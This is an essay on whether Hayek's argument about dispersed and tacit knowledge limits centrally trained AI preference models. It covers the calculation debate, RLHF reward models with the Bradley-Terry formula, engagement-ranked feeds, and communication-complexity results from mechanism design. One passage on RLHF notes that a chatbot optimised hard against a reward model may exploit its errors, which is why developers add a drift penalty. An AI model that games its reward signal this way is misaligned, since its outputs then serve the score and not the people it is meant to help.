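# Dispersed and tacit knowledge as a limit on centrally learned models of human preferences

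## Hayek's problem and how machines learn preferences

In 1945, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot use the knowledge on which good economic decisions depend. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, concerns particular circumstances such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and goes out of date quickly. Later writers added that much of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. The argument is part of the calculation debate, a dispute about socialism that began in 1920 and has never quite ended.

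A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence. Companies that run chatbots and recommendation feeds record what people click, watch, rate or prefer, and train models on these records to predict what people will want. The general aim, called value learning, is to infer what people want or value from data about them so that an AI system can act on it. Usually one organisation gathers the data and trains a single model that serves many people. This organisation, the centre, is in roughly the position of Hayek's planner. It doesn't plan production, but it too makes choices for people whose circumstances it knows only through the data it receives.

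### The calculation debate

Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's older colleague in Vienna, made the opening challenge in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns all the means of production. Its citizens receive coupons for consumer goods and may swap what they get, so these goods still acquire rates of exchange. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, the administration can observe that rate and has to respect it. But a coal mine has no price, because nobody in this state buys or sells one. Mises thought the consequences were fatal. The administration would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but he thought it could not work out whether to harness a river for electricity or extend a mine, because each project uses up many other goods and there is no common unit in which to add up the cost.

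Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, a history that takes Mises's side, set out his argument in three steps. Without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them; without a market, there are no prices that reflect scarcity; and without such prices, nobody can calculate rationally. In their example, even if platinum made better railway tracks, builders would still use steel because of platinum's price. Critics have disputed the first step. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, found no real argument in Mises for the necessity of private ownership, and held that calculation requires only that several separate parties control resources, which public ownership could also allow.

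One answer to Mises was to compute the missing prices. Economists had already shown that the conditions for a balanced economy can be written as simultaneous equations, which a planning office might in principle solve. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had counted 70,699 equations for a hypothetical economy of 100 people and 700 goods, and concluded that solving them was beyond human powers.

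Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, and in 1936 he proposed a way around the equations. A Central Planning Board would publish a list of prices for producer goods, starting with any prices it liked. Managers of state firms would treat these prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The Board would then raise the price of goods in shortage and lower the price of goods in surplus, repeating this until supply matched demand. It would not have to know why anyone wanted anything. As the economist Robert Heilbroner later put it, the Board could simply watch the stocks in its warehouses.

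Hayek's first reply, an essay of 1940 in *Individualism and Economic Order*, granted that trial and error would work if conditions stayed constant. Conditions change, so the practical test is which method adjusts faster and more completely. Hayek expected the Board's prices to change late, because managers would first have to report, officials would have to check the reports, and everyone would then have to receive the new list. The prices would also be coarse. The Board could price only whole classes of goods, so a manager would gain nothing from a special bargain or a local opportunity that the official list left out. Firms make ships, buildings and much heavy machinery to order, so these would hardly form a class the Board could price. Lange promised an answer for that autumn but took a quarter of a century to give one, according to Kowalik (1987) in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic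 Operation of a Socialist Society*.

Hayek made the better-known version of his case five years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Economists usually begin with data on what people want and what resources exist, and finding the best use of the resources is then a matter of logic. Hayek objected that these data are never "given" to a single mind and never can be. He was mostly thinking of humble knowledge of time and place, such as that of the shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, or the estate agent who knows of a passing opportunity. Later writers call this local knowledge. Statistics cannot convey it to a planner, Hayek argued, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. The person on the spot therefore has to decide. But that person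 also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek turned to prices to supply it.

If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin dries up, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who uses tin does not need to know which happened, or where, because the higher price is reason enough to use less. Some manufacturers switch to a substitute, which then becomes scarcer and more expensive, so its users look for substitutes of their own. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Each user also knows better than anyone else how badly their own workshop needs tin, and acts on that knowledge by buying more or less, without having to report it to anyone. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches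 dials. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and accepted that they work less well when prices are rigid.

By 1948, as Denis recounts, most economists thought the socialists had won the debate with Mises. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, many economists, including Heilbroner, said Mises had been right. Neither verdict settles much about the role of knowledge, since the Soviet economy had many other defects.

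### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference model is any trained model that predicts which option a person would choose or rate higher. Its most elaborate use is in training chatbots, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has been trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, and train it further on good answers written by people. This teaches the model to respond broadly like an assistant, but the gains are limited because good answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write one.

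The next step is to ask people which answers they prefer. An annotator, a person who judges model answers for training data, sees a question with two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgments. Someone asked a model if it knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The developers store the question, the two answers, and which one won, but not the person's reasons, which might have been accuracy or the note of caution.

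From many thousands of such records the developers fit the reward model, which is the name for a preference model in chatbot training. They assume that every answer *a* has a utility *u(a)*, a number standing for how good people find it, and that the chance of someone choosing *a* over *b* depends on the two utilities. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In the notation of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, slightly simplified, it reads:

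P(*a* over *b*) = e^*u(a)* / (e^*u(a)* + e^*u(b)*)

If the two utilities are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If *u(a)* is higher by 1, they choose *a* about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Because only the gap matters, utilities of 3 and 2 lead to the same prediction as utilities of 103 and 102. Comparisons can therefore show how good an answer is relative to others, but not in absolute terms.

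Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap between two answers' scores from the annotators' choices. If 73 out of 100 annotators picked *a*, the gap that best explains their choices is very nearly 1. Developers cannot collect a hundred votes on every pair of answers, and they also want scores for answers nobody has yet written. They therefore take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number. In a model such as LLaMA 7B, 4,096 numbers summarise the question and the answer, and the new layer turns them into a score. Training adjusts the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

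A comparison records which answer an annotator prefers but not how strongly, so an annotator who finds the rejected answer dangerous and one who finds it slightly clumsy produce the same data. A 73% share for *a* over *b* could mean that everybody wavers between the two, or that 73 out of 100 people firmly want *a* and 27 firmly want *b*. The formula fits both cases equally well. The difference between them is part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affected the judgment but is not among the model's inputs.

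Finally, the developers optimise the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score stands in for human judgment, so no annotator needs to look at these answers. But the reward model has errors, and a chatbot trained hard to score well may exploit them. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers drift from those of the model it started as. Training maximises the average reward minus τ times the drift, where τ is a number the developers choose. A large τ keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, so it learns little from the reward model. Lowering τ lets it learn more, but makes the result depend more on the reward model's accuracy.

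Developers now vary this recipe in several ways, and some of the variations matter for Hayek's problem, including when the comparisons are collected. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses logged data collected before training, from online RLHF, in which developers gather new comparisons as they go. Companies rarely stop after a single round, so it would be unfair to describe current practice as learning from one fixed dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers repeatedly update both the data and the reward model.

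*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a move towards feedback from AI judges and towards direct preference optimisation, which still learns from comparisons but without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward proofs and software that pass an automated check, which does not require anyone's preferences. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from this kind of training, so that progress is weak evidence of how well a machine can learn what people want.

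### How a recommender differs

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show someone. It also relies on a preference model, but its designers rarely ask people for judgments and instead predict their behaviour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the system learns a score for each combination of user, item and context, such as the time of day, the user's location or the type of device. It learns these scores from logs of what users bought, what they searched for and how long they lingered. The system then ranks the items by predicted score, highest first.

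The "For You" feed on the social network X is a concrete example. X released the code behind it on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported. According to X, the system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and a single model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one. Engagement means measured activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying to, sharing and dwelling on a post, as well as blocking or reporting its author. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions.

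Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, even if the predictions stay the same and are perfectly accurate. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while a second has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. If a reply counts as much as five likes, the second post ranks first, by 0.225 to 0.2. If a reply counts as much as twenty likes, the first post does, by 0.5 to 0.3. The log of likes and replies does not show how much a reply is worth to the person who writes it. Mises made a comparable point about money when he wrote that someone calculating the profit on a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through the loss of tourists.

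In another respect, the recommender is closer to Hayek's person on the spot than a standard reward model is, because it scores each post for a particular user at a particular moment, whereas a reward model usually gives an answer one score for everybody. It can also take in new behaviour almost at once. Hayek's two complaints about Lange's Board in 1940 were lateness and coarseness, and a modern feed greatly reduces both, at least for the things that a platform records.

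### Calculation and data

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that electronic computers let him answer Hayek briefly with "so what's the trouble?" A computer, he argued, could solve the equations in less than a second. He suggested that the market was itself a kind of computer, but a slow and old-fashioned one. He also acknowledged that some economies might be too complex for any machine, and that planners would have to check the computed forecasts for consumer goods against what people actually bought.

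His answer deals with Pareto's difficulty, which was the number of equations. It does less for Hayek's, which was where the figures in the equations would come from. Another market socialist, H. D. Dickinson, had already seen this problem in the 1930s. He still thought a planner could solve the equations, but he gave up the plan because the data would keep changing. Hayek had conceded in 1935 that central calculation involves no logical contradiction and is only hopelessly impractical. Better technology can weaken that kind of objection, and advocates of planning by computer have recently reopened the debate, citing machine learning.

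The centre that trains a preference model has far more computing power than Lange imagined and, unlike his Board, a detailed record of what individual people chose. It can keep adding to both. Does that remove the limit Hayek described, or does part of it remain however much data and computing power the centre acquires?

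## The argument, premise by premise

More computing power and longer records help the centre with some parts of Hayek's argument and leave other parts alone, so it matters what the parts are. Hayek wrote mostly about resources. But he described the problem as one of using them "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", so what people want was already among the things his planner could not see. Applied to preferences alone, the argument runs roughly like this:

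1. What a person wants in a particular case depends on facts about that case, and the person often knows these facts when the centre does not.
2. Many of the facts disappear when the centre groups cases into categories.
3. People cannot put some of the facts into words.
4. The facts change before the centre can act on them.
5. A good decision for the person depends on the facts.

Therefore the centre should leave the decision to the person, or make it with the person's "active coöperation".

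Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to suggest a quick dinner. Her oven broke this morning, which she knows but the company that trained the chatbot does not. The company groups her request with thousands of others for quick family meals, mostly from people with working ovens. Even the best-rated baked pasta is no use to her tonight, though a repairman may have fixed the oven by tomorrow. She also has a sense of how much novelty her children will tolerate, but would struggle to put it into words.

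She could mention the oven, which would be a small case of what Hayek called "active coöperation", a phrase he did not elaborate. So even if every premise is true, the argument counts against deciding for people from records alone, not against machines that learn what people want.

The argument requires that the person holds facts the centre lacks and that a good decision depends on them. The centre misses some of these facts because grouping hides them or because the person cannot put them into words, and it learns others too late because they change. Each of these reasons is enough on its own for the facts it affects. Addressing only one of them, as a fast-updating feed addresses the delay, therefore does not answer Hayek's argument.

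Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. He thought economists overlooked this because they looked at totals, which are much steadier than the details behind them. A factory keeps running because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver, but the annual output figures don't show this. Preferences may behave similarly. The share of people who order spicy food could stay the same for years while any one customer's wish for it changes from day to day.

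Hayek also accepted that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, which limits the argument a good deal. A pharmacologist, or a model trained on the pharmacological literature, is the right source on which two drugs are dangerous together, but Hayek gave the individual an advantage on questions like which side effect a patient would rather live with.

### How tacit knowledge entered the argument

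The premise about facts that people cannot put into words has a different history from the rest. Hayek's 1945 essay does not use the word "tacit", and most of the knowledge it describes is easy to state. The shipper knows which vessel has an empty hold and could tell anyone who asked. The difficulty is that there are many such facts and each matters only briefly. Hayek came closer to discussing unspoken skill when he remarked how much people in any occupation still have to learn after their theoretical training, but he did not pursue the point.

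Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, supplied the idea of tacit knowledge in the following two decades. He summarised it by saying that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a face, for example, without being able to list the features they went by. Festré and Østbye (2024) explain in *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* that Polanyi saw this as a process in which a person uses the details as clues while attending to the whole. He thought the process was a necessary part of all knowing, including general knowledge.

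Hayek took up the term but did not go that far. In *Hayek on tacit knowledge* (2010), Fuat Oğuz traces a shift in his writings from skills and "techniques of thought" in the 1930s to tacit knowledge in the 1960s, and finds that he used Polanyi's concept often without endorsing what it implied. Hayek may have hesitated because, if even physics rests on tacit skill, the planner's experts depend on it as much as the shipper does. Tacitness would then no longer separate the knowledge a centre can have from the knowledge it cannot.

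The American economist Don Lavoie did most to join the ideas of dispersed and tacit knowledge. In *National Economic Planning*, Lavoie (1985) renamed the Austrian school's "calculation problem" the "knowledge problem", a phrase Kirzner had used the year before in the title *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*. Lavoie credited the argument to Mises, Hayek and Kirzner, and said that Polanyi had shaped his own thinking. He traced the basic defect of nearly all planning proposals to a mistaken idea of human knowledge, which Polanyi called "objectivist" and Hayek "rationalistic" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2016). The book has an appendix on tacit knowledge, and a year later Lavoie published an article on the market as a way of discovering and conveying "inarticulate knowledge".

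Lavoie did not consider his version substantially different from the original, but it is a stronger argument. People can in principle report scattered facts, however many there are, but they cannot report what they are unable to put into words. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Keiichiro Kobayashi equates Hayek's knowledge of time and place with tacit knowledge, and adds that better computers would solve the problem if volume were the only difficulty. On that reading, the whole case against the computer depends on this knowledge being "tacit", a word Hayek did not use in 1945.

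Other writers distinguish dispersed knowledge from tacit knowledge. In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling separates the problem of coordinating scattered private knowledge from the problem that some knowledge is inarticulate or arises only when someone has to choose. She thinks the 1945 essay only begins to point towards the second problem. Her example of inarticulate knowledge, taken from Lavoie, is riding a bicycle, which most people can do without knowing the physics of balance. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, make a similar distinction within a single firm. A particular plant's production costs are local knowledge that the owner could write down, while the owner's loose sense of how far the plant could raise output in a hurry, and how that would affect morale, is tacit.

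Keeping the dispersed and tacit premises separate also helps the argument. If a model can learn from examples what people cannot state, the tacit premise becomes a much weaker objection to central learning, but the dispersed premise still applies because the woman's broken oven is still missing from the records.

### How strong a conclusion the premises support

Hayek wrote that the data "can never be so given" to a single mind, but at the end of the passage about tin he allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to have reached the market's solution. The remarks are consistent if he meant that such a mind is logically possible but no real society has a way to give it all the information.

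Some of Hayek's followers made a stronger claim than he did. Lavoie wrote that comprehensive planning is "logically incapable" of drawing on the scattered knowledge of thousands of minds, as a modern economy must. If that were true of preferences, no centre could ever decide as well as the people concerned, however well equipped it was. But a claim about logic needs something close to a proof, and Hayek's 1945 essay does not contain one. The tacit premise offers the best hope of a proof, but one would still have to show that knowledge nobody can state also cannot be inferred from behaviour.

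A more modest conclusion is that the centre could in principle gather the facts, but that doing so would not be worth the effort. The essay supports this version, but technology weakens it most directly. For example, someone who pays by card reports the purchase without extra effort.

The conclusion may also be that deciding centrally makes worse use of people's knowledge than some available alternative. This comparative version is closest to Hayek's own framing. He wrote that the choice between systems depends mainly on which will make fuller use of existing knowledge, and Rizzo and Whitman read him this way. They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's term "Nirvana fallacy" for judging a real arrangement against an unattainable ideal. They accuse defenders of planning of a related mistake, assuming that the planner already has the information and then observing that the plan works.

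By the same standard, it is unfair to criticise the centre just because a preference model sometimes recommends the wrong dinner. Friends do too, and people often choose badly for themselves. Hayek claimed that practically every individual has "some advantage" over everyone else because of what they know, but this need not be an overall advantage. A centre that lacks the particular facts may still do better if its general knowledge is good enough and those facts matter little.

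In Agoraphilia's *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), Whitman discussed policies that steer people away from their own mistakes, such as eating too much or saving too little. Policymakers with full information about people's true preferences and biases might well make them better off by their own standards. Without that information, he argued, nobody can conclude that the policies help, and in many circumstances they will do harm. Ignorance at the centre therefore removes the reason for assuming that a preference model serves people well, but it does not show that the model serves them badly.

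In a passage that Cory Massimino quotes in an essay for Econlib, Lavoie imagined supercomputers that surpass people in every mental respect, and argued that they would still achieve more by competing with one another than by following one plan. This argument does not depend on the limits of the human mind, so no advance in hardware would refute it. It is also inconsistent with the idea that only people can make the decisions. In value learning, it would favour many systems that each know a few people well over one system that serves everybody.

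### From planning an economy to learning preferences

Some writers apply Hayek's argument to AI with little change. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) presents his thesis as having the same structure as its own theory of how different minds can be aligned, and describes prices as a low-bandwidth channel between people who each see a different part of the world. But learning preferences differs from planning an economy in ways that could invalidate the argument.

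Hayek's planner had to divide scarce tin among people who all wanted it, whereas an assistant that helps one person plan a holiday takes nothing from anyone else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) distinguishes two common aims in the field, satisfying one person's preferences and satisfying the combined preferences of many, and criticises both. Hayek's concern with fitting millions of plans together applies to the second aim, since with one person there is nothing for a price to coordinate.

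The rest of the argument does not depend on scarcity, however. Rizzo and Whitman apply it to a single person's true preferences and think the difficulties become even greater. They imagine someone whose diet allows dessert at weekends. An observer who does not know this rule may see her eating dessert and conclude that she has broken her diet, when she is following it. If someone acts patiently in one situation and impatiently in another, an observer also cannot tell from the behaviour which of the two reflects what they really want, or whether they have made up their mind at all.

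An assistant with one user also seldom learns from that user alone. It starts from a model that a company trained on many people's judgments, and according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current fine-tuning methods treat those people's preferences as homogeneous and static. Until the assistant has learned enough about its user, it has to rely on what other people liked. The scarcity objection therefore removes the part of Hayek's argument about coordination but does not refute the five premises.

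The objection based on modern data is stronger. Hayek's planner worked from statistics that had already combined unlike things, whereas a platform can record each event separately. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) return to Hayek's own examples. A local shopkeeper might once have known best about surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that Walmart's analysts in Arkansas, using machine learning and detailed till records, can now know more than the shopkeeper.

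In their formal model, one argument for local ownership depends on whether local knowledge can be transferred. If a café manager can put effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes but cannot pass that knowledge to the franchise's headquarters, the business as a whole does better when she owns the shop and the ovens. She then has more reason to learn, because she could still profit from her knowledge if her dealings with headquarters broke down. Once AI can extract that knowledge and pass it on, this argument no longer holds.

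Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that event records undo much, but not all, of the grouping that Hayek complained about. A till records that a customer bought peppermint ice cream, but not that she bought it for a guest and dislikes it herself. The model also has to group cases itself, since it can predict a new choice only by treating it as similar to earlier ones. Its categories are much finer than a ministry's and it can revise them, but two situations with identical inputs will always get the same prediction.

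That limit is narrower than the one some readers have found in Hayek. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, took the remark that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. But Hayek's stated reason was that statisticians lump different things together, and a model that learns from individual records need not lump them in the same way. How much of this knowledge the model misses depends on what the records contain.

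The third difference is that Hayek could offer prices as an alternative to the planner. People on the spot can learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else, but values have no obvious equivalent. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, restates Hayek's argument as five conditions and applies them to companies that write software. Three hold there too: knowledge is dispersed, much of it is local and often tacit, and circumstances keep changing. The other two, a price system and the competition and property rights behind it, do not.

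For ordinary questions of efficiency, companies have rough substitutes for prices, such as budgets and performance targets, which eventually make failures visible. Gogoll argues that ethical knowledge has no such substitute. In one of his examples, a developer knows that part of a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they have asked the company to delete it. Other people in the company know who the users are and how vulnerable they might be. Judging whether the delay is wrong takes both kinds of knowledge, but no price signal brings them together. Gogoll calls this the ethical knowledge gap, in which the organisation as a whole may have the knowledge it needs for a decision, but the people deciding lack it at the time.

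Gogoll argues that handing the decision to the developer would not close the gap. The developer may see the 72 hours purely as a trade-off between speed and storage. Telling developers to report anything with ethical implications does not help either, because they would already have to know which details have them. If a developer speaks up, colleagues may dismiss the warning as outside an engineer's competence. Gogoll relies on other people's studies of software teams and does not measure the gap himself. He also grants that experienced developers sometimes understand both the technical details and their ethical implications. But his examples are specific enough to show that decentralisation can fail for much the same reason as planning.

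The lack of a price therefore weakens Hayek's remedy more than his diagnosis. People can make choices that affect only themselves without any signal from others. But when a choice affects other people, somebody has to find out how much they mind, and the person on the spot may know as little about that as the centre does.

Ratings and clicks might serve as the signal, but most ratings lose information that prices keep. Massimino argues in Econlib that votes and polls convey what people prefer but not what they would give up for it, while prices come from trades in which people did give something up. Most ratings are like polls in this respect, since an annotator gives up nothing by picking one answer over another. Prices are incomplete too, and Knowledge Problem concedes that they reflect only decisions to buy or sell, and so leave out much of what people know and prefer. *Markets and Metis*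 (2024), a comparison of Hayek with the political scientist James C. Scott, notes that Scott shared Hayek's suspicion of central planning but thought that capitalist markets also simplify perversely.

### What would count as evidence

All five premises are matters of degree, and observations could tell for or against each of them.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
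| The person holds facts the centre lacks | People with identical records choose differently, and each of them chooses the same way again when asked twice | A model that has only the records predicts people's choices as well as their own earlier answers do |
| Facts disappear in categories | People in the same category want different things, and more detail changes which option comes first | Finer records leave the predictions and the rankings much as they were |
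| People cannot state some facts | People choose consistently, but nobody can predict their choices from their explanations | A stranger who reads the explanations predicts the choices well |
| Facts change too soon | Predictions get noticeably worse between one update and the next | Old records predict as well as new ones |
| Good decisions depend on the facts | People judge choices made without the facts to be worse, even after living with the results | People are just as satisfied with those choices |

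Research on biases shows how the test for categories might work. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman of how people weigh the present against the future. In choices about money, 29% of the sample gave the present too much weight and 37% gave it too little. In choices about food, the figures were 15% and 7%. People also differed more within demographic groups than between them. A policy designed for the average person, or for the average member of a group, would therefore push many people in the wrong direction. This is good evidence against inferring what someone needs from their income or education, but weaker evidence against a model that can learn from years of that person's choices.

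Disagreement alone is weaker evidence of a hidden fact than it seems, because people also make careless choices. The first row of the table therefore requires the same answer twice. If someone picks a different recipe every time from an identical list under identical conditions, there may not be any hidden fact behind the choice, and no model could predict it much better than chance.

A single result can also support one premise while undermining another. Suppose the chatbot's recommendation improves once the woman mentions her oven. The fact mattered and the records lacked it, as Hayek would expect. But she could state it in one sentence, so tacit knowledge did not cause this failure, and the centre could have avoided it by asking.

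The hardest premise to test is that good decisions depend on the facts. If a good decision means the one the person would have made, the premise is nearly true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Testing it requires a separate standard for how well the decision turned out, such as the person's own judgment a week later. Companies that train preference models seldom collect this kind of data. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* similarly criticizes developers for substituting preferences for values and assuming that satisfying people's preferences will serve their values.

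## How much people would have to tell the centre

The centre can learn any fact that people can state, provided that passing it on isn't too great a burden. Hayek thought the burden was prohibitive but had no way to measure it. Economists and computer scientists later measured it by counting the messages that people have to send before anyone can choose a good outcome.

### Comparing economies by their messages

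The economist Leonid Hurwicz took the first step in 1960. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, writes that Hayek and Mises's dispute with Lange and Abba Lerner directly inspired Hurwicz. Economists had usually taken the economic system as given and asked what it would produce. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, describe the alternative of treating the system as the unknown and looking for a better one.

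According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a message centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. This definition is broad enough to cover both markets and ministries. It would also fit a company that collects ratings, trains a model on them and uses the model to decide what people see.

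Hurwicz could then compare mechanisms by how much people have to say. In what he called a command process, everyone sends the planner a full report and the planner sends back orders. This takes only two exchanges, but the reports are enormous. In a market-like process, an auctioneer adjusts prices, much as Lange's Board was meant to, and people reply only with what they would buy or sell. The messages are short, but the process may take a long time.

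In the 1970s and 1980s, Kenneth Mount, Stanley Reiter and James Jordan proved a theorem based on Hayek's remark about how little people in a market need to know. Maskin gives a simple version, in which people trade fixed stocks of *r* goods. In a market, each person has to know one number per good, its price, and report one number per good, the amount they want to trade. Strictly, the count is *r* − 1, because one of the numbers follows from the others. Any mechanism that always reaches an efficient result, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, needs at least this much information. Any other efficient mechanism that leaves nobody worse off than before they traded needs more.

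The theorem assumes that one person's consumption does not affect anyone else, that people prefer balanced mixtures of goods to extremes, and that people can divide goods as finely as they like. The last assumption is reasonable for flour but not for houses.

### Prices that nobody announced

In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) dropped these assumptions about tastes and divisibility. They were interested in auctions of items such as radio licences, where a bidder may want two licences together but have little use for either alone. With *L* different items there are 2^*L* − 1 possible bundles, which is 7 for three items and more than a billion for thirty. Nobody could report a value for each of a billion bundles, but auction designers hoped that a well-chosen series of questions would make most of these reports unnecessary.

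Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which no one would rather buy a different share. This holds even if the procedure never refers to prices, which is easy to see with one item and two people.

The Nobel Prize account has an example in which Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Suppose the two exchange some messages, from which everyone concludes that the piano is worth more to Peter. The messages have narrowed the range of values each of them could place on it. Each answers only from their own preferences, so any value still possible for Peter can occur together with any value still possible for Erika. If Peter's value might still be as low as 300 and Erika's as high as 400, the conclusion could be wrong. It is certain only if Peter's lowest possible value is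 at least as high as Erika's highest. Any price between those two values is one at which he would buy and she would sell.

With *L* items, the same reasoning gives a price for every bundle, and different people may face different prices. Nisan and Segal showed that the messages must then carry at least 2^*L* − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one person's preferences completely. For any preferences the first person might have, they construct a second person whose preferences make every division of the items equal in total value. Only one price is then possible for each bundle, and it equals the first person's value for that bundle.

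Accepting a result somewhat below the best may not greatly reduce how much people have to tell the centre. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half the possible value. Guaranteeing more than half with 40 items would require about 16 gigabytes of messages, which Nisan and Segal put at 164 years of continuous typing.

This result only partly supports Hayek. Prices are indispensable even when everyone is honest, but every procedure, including a market, faces the communication burden. When items combine in arbitrary ways, the list of prices is as long as the report a planner would have asked one bidder for, so Hayek's producer could no longer get by on watching a few prices.

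Prices reduce the communication needed when preferences are simpler. If items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, one price per item is enough, and people can find those prices with a manageable number of messages. If all the items are identical, finding the best allocation exactly still takes *L* numbers, but getting close takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of *L*.

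The difficulty also arises only when there are at least two people to satisfy. A single user who could choose any combination of 40 features for a holiday could convey her favourite in 40 bits, one yes or no for each feature, if she knew what it was. The gigabytes are needed to reconcile one person's wishes with another's.

### One report or several rounds

*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) studies a setting without bundles and still finds a large difference between ways of communicating. There are *n* people and *n* items. Each person wants just one item and is equally happy with any on their private list. The centre tries to give as many people as possible an item from their list.

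Dobzinski and colleagues present their work as a formal version of Hayek's argument. They treat interaction, meaning communication in several rounds, as the main difference between markets and central planning. In their model of planning, everyone sends the centre one short message at the same time, and the centre assigns the items using only these messages. In their model of a market, people write messages on a board that everyone can read, so their later messages can depend on what others wrote earlier.

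Suppose four people accept {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {A}, and each may report one acceptable item. If they all name A, the centre can give A to only one of them and does not know who would accept B, C or D, so it can be sure of satisfying only one person. Yet giving them B, C, D and A, in that order, would satisfy everyone. If people pick at random from their lists, they will all name A one time in eight, and if they pick the first item alphabetically, they always will.

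Now suppose the price of an item rises whenever someone gets it. The first person gets A, and its price rises slightly. In the second round, the second and third people would still accept A, but C and D are now cheaper than A, so they name those and get them. The fourth accepts only A, so names it again at the higher price and takes it from the first person. In the third round the first person names B, and all four have what they want. Nobody had to send a full list. Three people learned from the price of A that others wanted it, and they had alternatives that the centre didn't know about.

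With four items, of course, everyone could simply have sent the full list, which takes four yes-or-no answers. With a million items it takes a million, while naming a single item takes about 20 bits. The theorem of Dobzinski and colleagues concerns what the centre loses by accepting only short messages. They measure the loss by an approximation factor, the number of people the centre could have satisfied divided by the number it does satisfy. If everyone sends at most *n*^ε bits, for a small ε, then:

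- when people follow a fixed rule in composing their messages, the factor can be as bad as roughly *n*^(1−ε);
- when they may also choose at random, it can still be as bad as roughly *n*^(1/2−2ε).

These bounds are close to the best possible. If each person names one acceptable item at random, the factor is at worst about √*n*. For a million people that is 1,000, ignoring constants, so a centre that could have satisfied everyone might satisfy only about a thousand of them.

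The proof for fixed rules constructs two cases that the centre cannot tell apart. In the first, everybody has the same short list of items, so only a few people can get anything on it. There are far more possible lists than short messages, so most people would have sent the same message with many other lists. The second case replaces these people's lists with others that produce the same messages, leave out whatever the centre assigned to each person, and together cover a quarter of all the items. The centre receives the same messages and makes the same assignment, which still satisfies only a few people, though a different assignment could satisfy about a quarter of everyone.

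This trick fails when people choose at random, so the second proof uses a different one. In a version with 10,000 people and 10,000 items, 200 of the items are popular. Each person's list contains a random 100 of these and one of the other 9,800, but people don't know which of their items are popular. If the centre knew every list, it could satisfy more than 6,000 people, because the rare items are spread so widely. But if each person names one random item from their list, only about 100 people name their rare one. The centre can satisfy them and give the 200 popular items to others, for a total of about 300 people.

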